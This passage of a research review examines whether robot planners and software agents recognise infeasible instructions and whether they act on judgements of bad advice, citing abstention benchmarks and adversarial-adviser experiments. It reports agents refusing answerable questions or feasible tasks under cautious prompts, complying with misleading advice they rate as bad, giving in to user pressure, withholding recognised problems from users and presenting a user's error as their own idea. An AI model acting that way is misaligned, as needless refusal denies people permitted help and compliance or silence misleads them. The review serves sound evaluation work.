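The written reasoning of two smaller models suggests why. One wrote that the washing machine was missing from the list and that this was a problem, then wrote that the machine might be "implied but not listed" and spent the rest of its reasoning trying to make the task work. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often this happens. The inference has some basis, since a robot's list of objects is often incomplete and people seldom mention a washing machine they don't own. It would be a good reason to search or ask, but not to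 plan as though the machine were there.

Chakraborty and colleagues then let three of the smaller models correct their answers, after telling them either that the answer was inconsistent with the scene or which objects the scene lacked. The table shows *P* in VirtualHome, in per cent.

| Model | Distractor: no feedback | Distractor: objects named | Contradiction: no feedback | Contradiction: general feedback | Contradiction: objects named |
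|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.5 | 0.0 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.0 | 5.3 | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 72.7 | 0.3 | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

Feedback that names the absent objects is an outside check, because it requires a reliable list of what the scene contains. This feedback almost eliminated mentions of absent objects that the task didn't need. When the task depended on the absent objects, the models still mentioned between a quarter and two fifths of them, even after being told that they didn't exist. Those remaining errors are hard to attribute to a failure to notice that the objects were missing.

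A plan can also be wrong without inventing anything. One model, told to pick up a cat and stroke it, wrote that there was no cat, then set a goal of picking up and holding some clothes. Another was told to wax the dust off a vehicle and planned to remove dust from a bed and a door. The last column of the HEAL table matters because of such plans. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model there, wrote goals in about a quarter of the contradiction cases in which it invented no objects.

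Refusals were much rarer when the researchers had only removed some of the needed objects. Among outputs without invented objects, the five models tested left the plan empty or refused in 2.7% to 20.0% of cases. HEAL's standard may be too harsh, however. If only the detergent is missing, a robot that loads the clothes and reports the missing detergent has arguably done better than one that does nothing, but HEAL would count its plan as a failure.

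### RoboAbstention: photographs and newer models

HEAL's main tests describe the scene in text, which spares the model the work of seeing. RoboAbstention, which Yeke and colleagues published in May 2026, uses photographs and newer models. The researchers took 250 images from each of five robotics datasets and generated the instructions in three phases:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes each image in a fixed format that covers the visible objects, their colours, states, sizes and locations. It also lists a few ordinary objects that are absent and would be surprising in that scene.
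2. A program applies fixed rules to the description. Two red bowls make an ambiguous request, a monitor that is already off makes a false premise, and an object larger than a container makes an infeasible placement.
3. The program inserts the results into one of 171 templates, such as "pick up the [colour] [object]".

Keeping one instruction per category for each image left 6,069 instructions. Only the first phase depends on a learned model, but its mistakes affect the later phases. If Claude overlooks a mug behind the kettle, the program may label a feasible request for the mug as impossible.

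GPT 5.4 Mini classified each response as an attempt to act or an abstention. Its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 responses. The table shows abstention rates (%) for three of the six planners and the average across all six.

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT 5.4 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 75.2 | 31.7 | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| Subjective request | 31.8 | 60.3 | 16.9 | 25.0 |
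| Contradictory request | 36.3 | 16.6 | 29.0 | 23.7 |
| Missing capability | 44.8 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| Underspecified request | 20.5 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 12.0 |
| False premise | 28.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Physically infeasible | 26.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| Ambiguous object | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| All instructions | 39.0 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 20.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best overall. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planner built for robots, abstained less than half as often. A robot could carry out the ambiguous, subjective and underspecified requests by guessing. Without those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rises to 48.3% and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's to 19.6%, while GPT 5.4's falls slightly to 12.0%. Guessing at vague requests therefore explains only part of the low scores.

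Model size made little difference to abstention within the GPT 5.4 family. GPT 5.4 abstained on 12.9% of instructions, the Mini version on 14.2% and the Nano version on 12.5%. More reasoning lowered the rate for GPT 5.4 Mini, but only at the medium and high settings. It abstained on 14.2% of instructions without reasoning, 14.8% at the low setting, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. Its abstention rate on missing objects fell from 12.7% to 4.6%, similar to the effect of thinking on Gemini 2.5 Flash in HEAL.

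Yeke and colleagues also had GPT 5.4 Mini group the cases in which GPT 5.4 failed to abstain. In the largest group, with 964 cases, the planner chose arbitrarily between possible targets. In another 702, it treated an uncertain object as though the image had confirmed it, and in 430 it invented an object. In 180, it planned an ordinary action despite a contradiction in the instruction.

Some of the smaller groups look less like mistakes. In 137 cases, the planner got round a ban on touching or handling something by acting indirectly, such as by pushing a cup with a cloth. That would satisfy someone who didn't want fingerprints on the cup. In 188 cases, the planner proposed a physical test, such as squeezing an object to see if it was soft. The benchmark assumes that the robot has no sense of touch, but a camera can often show whether something gives way under a gripper.

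The ordinary prompt may also have lowered the scores. It tells the model to respond with what it would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented", and it doesn't mention that the model can decline, so a model that recognised the problem might still have written a plan.

### Two readings of a large rise

Yeke and colleagues tested three prompts on 1,000 of the instructions to see whether prompting could help. The first, a defensive prompt, describes abstaining as "a valid and expected robot behavior" and lists the situations that call for it. The second permits abstaining more briefly, then gives worked examples. The third combines the list and the examples.

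| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT 5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Defensive | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| Examples | 90.5 | 76.0 |
| Both | 93.6 | 88.6 |

The models may have been able to recognise these instructions all along, but declined them only when the prompt allowed it. If so, training or prompting could fix most of the problem. Alternatively, the prompt may have made the models refuse more instructions of every kind, including ones that the robot could carry out.

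The researchers report no results on feasible instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the models have an unused ability to recognise infeasible ones or refuse indiscriminately. The judge also labels each response only as acting or abstaining, so a robot that declines to fetch a rubber duck because the table looks crowded gets the same credit as one that notices there is no duck.

Some details of the prompts favour each reading. The defensive prompt tells the model to go ahead when a task is "clear, feasible, and grounded in the image", which should keep a model that can tell the difference from abstaining on feasible tasks. But the list of situations closely follows the benchmark's eight categories, so the model is told roughly what it will be tested on, and eight of the nine worked examples end in abstention.

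The *ConflictVLA-Bench* results fit indiscriminate refusal better, because prompting the VLAs to check the instruction lowered success on valid tasks by about the same proportion as it lowered completions under conflict. But a planner that can follow a page of instructions may respond differently to such a prompt.

### AbstainEQA: adding the answerable questions

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces AbstainEQA, a benchmark that tests a robot that answers questions about a building instead of acting in it. The benchmark has 1,636 unanswerable questions and 1,636 answerable ones, which serve as the kind of control that RoboAbstention lacks. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things the robot hasn't observed, such as whether the bathroom floor is wet when the robot hasn't been in the bathroom. Others assume something false, such as asking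 what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear there.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models in the main comparison. With an ordinary prompt, it abstained on 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, while people abstained on 91.2%. On questions with false assumptions, it abstained on 39.7% and people on 94.2%. GPT-5 abstained on 22.2% of the unanswerable questions overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.0%.

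Wu and colleagues then added prompts much like those in RoboAbstention. One is a short note that the question may require abstention, and the other lists the possible reasons. They tested these on a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and on HM-EQA, a system that explores a simulated building before it answers. Because the two sets of questions are the same size, the published figures also reveal how often each system refused an answerable question. If *h* is the percentage of unanswerable questions refused and *f* the percentage of answerable ones refused, then

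accuracy = ½(*h* + 100 − *f*), so *f* = *h* + 100 − 2 × accuracy

For Qwen with its ordinary prompt, *h* is 28.6 and accuracy is 60.0, so *f* is 28.6 + 100 − 120.0 = 8.6.

| System | Prompt | Unanswerable refused (*h*) | Answerable refused (*f*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 28.6 | 8.6 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Short note | 75.9 | 57.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | List of reasons | 61.9 | 41.2 | 20.7 |
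| HM-EQA | Ordinary | 27.2 | 20.7 | 6.5 |
| HM-EQA | Short note | 81.5 | 64.7 | 16.8 |
| HM-EQA | List of reasons | 99.5 | 100.0 | −0.5 |

The prompts made Qwen refuse more often, but the difference between its refusal rates on answerable and unanswerable questions barely changed, so it got no better at telling them apart. HM-EQA got somewhat better at this with the short note. With the list of reasons, it refused every answerable question and nearly every unanswerable one. That would look like a near-perfect result under RoboAbstention's scoring, which counts only unanswerable questions.

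The number of each kind of error depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 50 people, 32.4% of 500 questions called for abstention. At that rate, Qwen with its ordinary prompt would answer about 231 of every 1,000 questions when it shouldn't, and would refuse about 58 that it could answer. The short note would cut the unwarranted answers to 78 but raise the needless refusals to 389.

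This is good evidence that a small model from early 2025 and one exploring system refuse indiscriminately, but not that stronger models do. In a related test, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about 44% of unanswerable questions and only 4% of answerable ones. That difference of 40 points is twice Qwen's, so prompting might have helped Gemini more, but the prompting experiment didn't include it.

Reasoning made a larger open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, refuse less often on both unanswerable questions (from 31.3% to 21.7%) and answerable ones (from 4.5% to 2.0%).

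Training raised the scores, apparently by teaching the model to rely on the wording of the questions rather than the images. After training on examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B sorted answerable from unanswerable questions with 86.5% accuracy. It scored 85.9% with random images and did just as well as the original after training on text alone. The model had learned that certain words, such as "who", tend to appear in unanswerable questions. A home robot trained this way might refuse to say who is at the door even when it can see the visitor. The same weakness could affect models trained to decline robot instructions, including the VLA that learned from jar-closing scenes in which the jar was always present.

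### What newer models can do

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) tested three small current models in November 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. The test has 25 tasks for an assembly robot and 25 for a delivery robot, each written in four versions (clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe), so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

Each model read a text description of the robot and the scene, then classified the instruction ten times. The most common answer was correct for 93.4% to 99.4% of the instructions, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. A model that labelled every instruction infeasible would have been correct for about a quarter of them. When given a plain prompt to answer in one word (execute, ask or refuse), the models answered "execute" for 98% of the clear instructions on average. On household instructions from other sources, classification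 was less accurate, at 82.3% to 94.9%, and the models answered "execute" for 92% of the clear ones.

These results strongly suggest that models can recognise infeasible plans but don't use that ability, at least when the scene is described in text. The description lists every available object and ability, so a model can detect a missing tool by reading the list, without having to decide whether a shadow behind the kettle is a mug. The prompt also asks directly whether anything is wrong with the instruction, while a planner in normal use has to check without being asked.

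Derner also shows that extra caution can stop agents from carrying out clear instructions. CATWAY is a gate that combines the ten classifications with the model's scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, then picks the response with the lowest expected loss. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model, but it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt, mostly because it asked more questions.

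Larger models don't always judge feasibility well when asked. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested software agents, which have a fixed set of tools but no body. They recorded which tools several models used to complete each task, then removed the tools common to every successful attempt. This produced 1,036 tasks, and people who checked a sample agreed that over 94% of it was infeasible.

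Every agent had to judge whether a task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 still went ahead with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, and the worst model, Qwen3.5-9B, with 73.9%. Permission to stop therefore didn't ensure that agents rejected infeasible tasks, although a few of these tasks may have been achievable another way. Cheng and colleagues also report success rates on the original tasks, but those rates don't separate wrong decisions to stop from other failures.

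Reasoning helped in these tests, unlike in HEAL and RoboAbstention. This may be because an agent told to judge feasibility can use extra reasoning to look for missing tools, whereas a planner told to complete a task may use it to find a way round the obstacle. If so, a designer should ask whether the task is feasible in a separate step, before asking for a plan.

Whether models recognise a fault also depends on its kind. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models handle explicit conflicts between requirements far better than missing information. Similarly, models in RoboAbstention abstained on an average of 23.7% of contradictory requests and 12.0% of underspecified ones. A model can find a contradiction in the wording of a request, but to notice missing information it has to work out what the request should have included.

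Needless refusals also occur in planning, though there is little data on how often. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) reports that a planner declared executable instructions impossible in two of 12 cases examined. In one, the planner asked which of two objects the person meant, got no useful answer, and refused instead of making a reasonable guess.

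Current models can evidently tell feasible instructions from infeasible ones when they are given a complete description and asked directly. It remains unknown whether the planners in RoboAbstention were doing the same with photographs when their rates rose to around 90%.

### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would give a planner the same instruction in two different scenes. Researchers would photograph a table with a rubber duck on it, remove the duck, and photograph the table again. The planner would receive "give me the rubber duck" with each picture, under both the ordinary prompt and the defensive one. Since the instruction is the same for both pictures, the planner couldn't succeed by associating certain words with refusal. VLN-NF comes close for navigation, but its feasible and infeasible instructions name different objects.

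The two readings predict different results. The figures here are invented.

| Prompt and reading | Refuses without the duck | Refuses with the duck |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 15% | 2% |
| Defensive prompt, unused ability | 90% | 5% |
| Defensive prompt, indiscriminate refusal | 90% | 80% |

The test wouldn't have to be large. With 500 pairs, a true refusal rate of 5% on the feasible pictures would be measured as between about 3% and 7% in most runs. The test should include several prompts that urge increasing caution, because a single prompt might be too strong. If every increase in correct refusals comes with a matching increase in needless ones, the prompts are only making the model more willing to refuse.

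The judge should also record the reason for each refusal, because "I don't see a duck" is evidence that the model recognised the problem, while "I can't do that safely" is not. *OntoPlan* (2026) usefully sorts responses to infeasible tasks into four categories: a request for clarification, a plan aimed at the wrong goal, a plan that can't be executed, and no plan at all. The last category keeps a planner that broke down from getting credit for declining. However, the study has only ten infeasible tasks, too few to settle the question.

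Benchmarks should score questions and refusals separately, because a needless question does less harm than a needless refusal. Derner sets the penalty for executing an infeasible instruction at 3, for refusing a clear one at 4, and for asking about either at 1. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability *p* and otherwise infeasible. The average penalty is then 3(1 − *p*) for executing, 4*p* for refusing and 1 for asking. The robot should therefore execute when *p* is above 2/3, refuse when it is below 1/4, and ask in between. A benchmark that counts questions and refusals together can't show whether a planner asks and refuses at the right times.

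Models may well recognise some kinds of fault better than others, so each kind needs enough pairs of its own. RoboAbstention has 1,250 requests for missing objects but only 50 physically infeasible requests. If planners reliably refused requests for missing objects and still fetched objects that were present, a designer could rely on the prompt to handle that fault. An outside check would then be needed mainly for faults the model can't detect from an image, such as a bowl too slippery to grip.

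## Whether agents that recognise bad advice stop following it

An agent can recognise that advice is bad and still follow it. In HEAL, one model wrote that the washing machine was missing, then planned as though it were there. If agents often do this, better judgement won't be enough to make them safe, and designers will also have to make sure that agents act on that judgement. The most direct experiments on this question use software and web agents, so applying their results to robots is an inference.

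### Judging well and choosing badly

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured judgement and action separately. They tested six models on 24 tasks of three kinds:

- Web navigation: the agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game, while avoiding pages with viruses.
- Shopping: the agent picks the best of four listings for the same item, one of which is a scam.
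- Code merging: the agent picks one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one repairs a security flaw.

Another model, GPT-5, acted as the adviser. It knew the right answer and sent the agent a message before every move. It was told either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice, sometimes towards the worst one. The agent's instructions described the message only as a suggestion from an outside adviser.

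Without an adviser, the models succeeded in 71.2% of cases on average. Misleading advice lowered this to 30.6%, and helpful advice raised it to 91.1%.

The researchers then asked the models to give the advised action a value from −1 (completely against the task's objective) to +1 (the best possible progress). The table gives success rates in per cent and the average values.

| Task | No adviser | Misleading advice | Helpful advice | Value of bad action | Value of good action |
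|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2 | 29.2 | 83.3 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| Shopping | 67.8 | 21.7 | 91.7 | −0.48 | +0.65 |
| Code merging | 66.7 | 40.8 | 98.3 | −0.32 | +0.92 |

Shopping agents given misleading advice did slightly worse than if they had picked a listing at random, even though the models assigned the recommended listings a clearly negative value on average. All six models assigned higher values to good actions than to bad ones. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can judge advice but trust the adviser naively, perhaps because their training rewards them for satisfying users.

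The averages only partly support this conclusion. A model could rate most scams below zero and a few above it, and follow the advice only in those few cases. To show that an agent acts against its own judgement, researchers have to compare its judgement and its choice in the same case. Claude Opus 4.8 gave bad actions an average of only −0.17, the least negative of the six models, so poor judgement may partly explain why its success at web navigation fell from 75% to zero.

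### Letting the judgement decide

Robinson and colleagues also built a remedy, which they call a vigilance harness. It is a program that calls the model several times and then chooses the action itself:

1. One call receives the adviser's message and extracts the action it recommends.
2. A separate call, which doesn't receive the message, gives that action a value *v* between −1 and 1.
3. The program uses *v* to update λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
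4. Another call, which receives neither the message nor the value, picks the action the agent would take on its own.
5. If the two actions differ, the program compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. It carries out the advised action if λ is higher and the agent's own action if τ is higher.

For the update, the program treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood that the adviser is helpful, given this advice alone, and combines it with the previous λ using Bayes' rule:

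*P* = (1 + *v*)λ / [(1 + *v*)λ + (1 − *v*)(1 − λ)]

It then moves λ part of the way towards *P*:

λ_new = λ + α|*v*|(*P* − λ)

In the experiments, λ starts at 0.5 and α is 0.5. The final choice is the action *a* that maximises

τ × [*a* is the agent's own choice] + λ × [*a* is the advised action]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose an adviser tells the soap robot to load a washing machine that isn't there, and the model values this at −0.8. Then *P* is 0.1, and λ falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.34. If τ is 0.7, the robot ignores the advice and does what it would have done alone. If the adviser had instead suggested looking in the utility room, and the model valued that at +0.8, λ would rise only to 0.66, so the robot would ignore this advice too.

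The formulas explain much of how the harness behaves. Starting from 0.5, a single update gives λ = 0.5 + 0.25*v*|*v*|, which always lies between 0.25 and 0.75. In shopping and code merging, the agent makes only one choice. With τ at 0.2, it should therefore always follow the advice, and with τ at 0.8, it should never do so. With τ at 0.5, it should follow the advice exactly when the model values the action above zero. The success rates (in per cent) fit this:

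| Method | Shopping, misleading | Shopping, helpful | Code, misleading | Code, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 21.7 | 91.7 | 40.8 | 98.3 |
| Harness, τ = 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 58.3 | 93.3 | 55.0 | 100.0 |
| Harness, τ = estimated success alone | 66.7 | 71.7 | 63.3 | 83.3 |
| Harness, τ = 0.8 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 68.3 |

The row for τ = 0.5 is the most informative because there the model's judgement alone decides whether the agent follows the advice. Misleading advice did much less damage than without the harness, and helpful advice worked at least as well. In shopping, misleading advice lowered performance by 46 percentage points without the harness and by about 10 with it, presumably because the models valued some bad listings above zero. In code merging, the loss fell from 26 points to about 12. So the models had usable judgement that they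 weren't acting on, especially in shopping, but in some cases they failed to recognise bad advice.

This split is rough because the harness also hides the adviser's argument from the model call that estimates the action's value. A model that has read a persuasive argument may judge the action more favourably, so part of the improvement may come from shielding the agent's judgement from the argument rather than from making the agent act on that judgement.

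The version of the harness that Robinson and colleagues recommend, which sets τ to the agent's estimated success alone, is less useful when the adviser might be helpful. Across all three kinds of task, it raised success under misleading advice to 66.9%, while a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised it only to about 49%. But the harness lowered success under helpful advice from 91.1% to 73.9%. If half of all advisers were misleading, the agent would succeed about 70% of the time with the harness and 71% if it ignored every adviser.

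Setting τ to 0.5 would do better than either in shopping and code merging, but not in web navigation, where success was 45.8% with misleading advice and 33.3% with helpful advice, far below what the agents achieved alone. The models gave even the right links a value close to zero, so the agents may have kept switching between the adviser's route and their own.

Robinson and colleagues also tested the models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It is the closest of their tasks to a robot's work, although the models received it as tidy text. The player can't pull a box, so a bad push can be impossible to undo. Misleading advice lowered success by 20.0 percentage points on average. The models still valued good moves above bad ones, but they judged bad moves less harshly than in the other tasks, and the warning worked better than the harness. A remedy that depends on the model's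 judgement may therefore be weaker where the agent has to reason about space.

In these experiments, GPT-5 had the right answer and argued against it, whereas a robot's hallucinating planner gives bad advice by mistake. The harm could be smaller for a robot because its planner isn't trying to pick the worst option, or larger because the robot has no good plan of its own. The agents could also execute every action GPT-5 recommended, so the study doesn't test how agents respond to infeasible advice.

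### Well-meant suggestions from a user

In *XYEval*, Wu and colleagues planted mistakes that a well-meaning user might make. For most of the benchmarks, a language model received the task and its correct answer, then wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion beginning "I think". For simulated customer service, people wrote the suggestions. For example, a passenger seeking compensation for a flight might add that an upgrade to business class would solve everything. The suggestions were opinions rather than orders, so the agent could ignore them and still do what the user asked.

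Another language model read the records and marked where each agent disagreed with the user and where it explicitly accepted a wrong suggestion. Outside customer service, such acceptance was negligible unless someone had planted a suggestion, which made it much more common. It occurred mostly in runs that failed.

In failed programming runs, agents often accepted the bad suggestion almost at once. In successful runs, some agents spotted the flaw immediately, while others gathered evidence against the suggestion as they worked.

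Accepting bad advice didn't always ruin the result. When Wu and colleagues ordered two Gemini models to follow the wrong suggestions exactly, the models still solved 50.2% and 60.6% of the programming tasks, because they could run tests and correct their work. A robot can't always do the same, because some physical actions, such as pouring bleach into the wrong container, can't be undone.

When agents accepted a bad suggestion, they mostly don't seem to have recognised that it was bad. In 53.5% to 89.3% of these cases, depending on the model, the agent treated the suggestion as fact without evaluating it. The share in which it expressed doubt but complied anyway ranged from 2.1% for GPT 5.5 to 19.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests refining Robinson and colleagues' conclusion. A model may be able to assess an action's value when asked but never do so unprompted. If so, designers could improve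 an agent's decisions a lot just by making it evaluate each recommendation before acting on it.

The customer-service runs are better evidence that recognition doesn't always change behaviour. In 92.1% of them on average, the agent recognised in its private reasoning either the flaw in the user's suggestion or the company policy that ruled it out. Yet the wrong suggestions lowered the scores of the three Gemini models by 23 to 32 points, more than the runs where the agent missed the problem could easily explain. Depending on the model, the agent didn't tell the user about the problem in 23.0% to 33.8% of the runs where it had recognised it.

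Pressure from the user can also override a correct judgement. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that policy forbade a refund for a completed flight, and refused. The user then asked whether the agent was calling them a liar and demanded a supervisor. The agent gave up and transferred the call, although nothing about the flight or the policy had changed.

Some agents came to treat the user's error as their own idea. In one programming task, the user wrongly suggested changing a particular function, and the agent later said its "gut feeling" was that this function was the culprit. To check that this wasn't coincidence, Wu and colleagues ran the same tasks without the suggestions. For both models they examined, agents presented the suggested idea as their own in more than twice the share of extracted claims when the user had made the suggestion.

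An agent can't trace a failure to bad advice if it loses track of which ideas came from its adviser. The vigilance harness avoids this by recording the advised action separately from the agent's own choice. A robot that merges everything into one running summary could attribute its adviser's mistakes to itself and keep relying on the adviser.

Wu and colleagues also tested two warnings. A general warning that users sometimes propose the wrong solution reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative drop in performance on command-line tasks from 46.7% to 18.3%, but made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks (10.9% without the warning and 11.1% with it). A specific warning that quoted the wrong suggestion and forbade the agent to follow it cut the drop to 3.3% on the command-line tasks and eliminated it on the programming tasks.

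So the agent could reject advice when an outside source gave it a firm verdict. In HEAL, by contrast, models that were told which objects were absent still mentioned many of them when the task depended on those objects. This may be because HEAL supplied only a fact, while Wu and colleagues also gave an order. It may also be because Wu and colleagues' agents still had a correct solution to find, while the HEAL models had no valid plan to find.

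### Trusting partners in simulated homes

The evidence from embodied agents is less direct. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, VLAs kept pursuing invalid goals but did not separately state whether those goals were valid, while the grid-world agents with corrupted advisers were designed to act on their estimates. Studies of teamwork address the question more directly, because each agent has to decide whether to believe what another language model tells it.

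Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, paired agents that moved objects around simulated homes and sent each other messages. The agents, most of them running on GPT-4, agreed on plans without arguing. The researchers suggest that language models learn in training to follow instructions and trust their partners, and they warn that this could make a team less efficient if one partner were malicious.

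This is an observation, not a test, because no partner deliberately gave bad advice. Turning off communication between the artificial agents also didn't significantly slow them down, so the experiment would have been a poor way to measure the harm from trusting a bad message.

Some trust is also reasonable because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent's memory goes out of date when its partner moves things. If the agent remembers the soap in the kitchen but its partner reports that it is in the bathroom, the partner may well be right.

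*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents when the information itself is wrong. The agents collect household objects in a simulator, using camera images and a list of places where each object might be. The researchers either added 30% false locations to the list or removed the locations. The table gives success rates (%) on 96 tasks.

| Model | Agents | Accurate list | False locations added | No locations |
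|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 90.6 | 76.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 91.7 | 82.3 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 58.3 | 54.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 85.4 | 78.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 29.2 |

False locations lowered a single agent's performance by 4 to 15 percentage points, while having no locations lowered it by 36 to 58. An agent that rejected the whole list because parts of it were wrong would have done far worse than one that used the list and checked it. In the web and shopping tasks, by contrast, agents did well alone and had less to lose by ignoring the adviser. How much a robot should trust a flawed adviser therefore depends partly on how well it can manage without one.

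False locations may harm a single agent somewhat more than the table suggests. Agents given false lists had 80 steps to finish, while the single-agent figures for accurate lists match those from an earlier experiment that allowed only 60.

Liu and colleagues conclude that teamwork brings the largest relative gain when the information is partly false. Almost all the evidence for this comes from GPT-5-mini, where a second agent added six successes out of 96 with the false locations and one with the accurate list. For the two Qwen models, the relative gains were almost the same in both conditions.

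These tests measure how well agents recover from false information more than how well they judge it, because an agent usually can't tell that a location is false until it gets there. Going to an empty shelf also wastes only a few steps. A false report from a partner is closer to bad advice. In 1% to 1.5% of team runs, one agent wrongly believed that the task was complete and told the others, which could make the whole team stop early. Success was 73.7% lower in these runs when the agents could work independently, and 40.9% lower when they had to pass objects to each other.

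The other agents had some way to check the claim, because their prompts included a record of progress on the task. But Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often agents noticed the contradiction and stopped anyway. Teams did correct some mistakes, with agents correcting themselves or each other in 16.9% of runs with independent work and 6.9% of runs with handovers.

### Testing recognition and action together

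A decisive experiment would record a robot's judgement and its action in the same situation. An adviser might tell the robot to put soap in the washing machine, once in a room that has a machine and once in an otherwise identical room that doesn't. Just before the robot acts, the researchers would copy its model and memory and ask the copy whether the robot can carry out the advice. The original would continue without being asked, because the question might make it more careful.

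Suppose the robot receives 100 infeasible recommendations, with these invented results:

| The copy's verdict | Recommendations | Robot tries to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 80 | 40 |
| Feasible | 20 | 18 |

The wrong-advice acceptance rate is 58%. If the robot rejected everything that its copy judged infeasible, the rate would fall to 18%. If the copy instead recognised all 100 recommendations as infeasible but the robot still followed half of them, the rate would fall only to 50%. A designer with these results should work on getting the robot to act on its copy's judgement before trying to improve that judgement. If the robot instead rejected nearly everything its copy recognised as infeasible, but the copy recognised little, better perception or an outside check would help more.

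The researchers could test this directly by adding runs in which a program blocks any action that the copy judges infeasible. The rooms with a washing machine would show how much sound advice the program blocks by mistake. Having another copy judge the same action without seeing the adviser's message would show whether the adviser's argument distorts the judgement. About 400 recognised cases would be enough to measure, to within five percentage points, how often the robot follows advice it has judged infeasible.

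The robot also needs a reasonable alternative, such as telling the person that there is no machine. Otherwise, it might follow advice it has judged infeasible only because it has no other option. The test should include faults that a camera can't reveal, such as a bowl too slippery to grip, and record whether the robot stops taking the advice after its first failed attempt. A VLA that outputs only movements can't say whether advice is feasible, so this version of the experiment works only for planners and for VLAs that can also answer questions.
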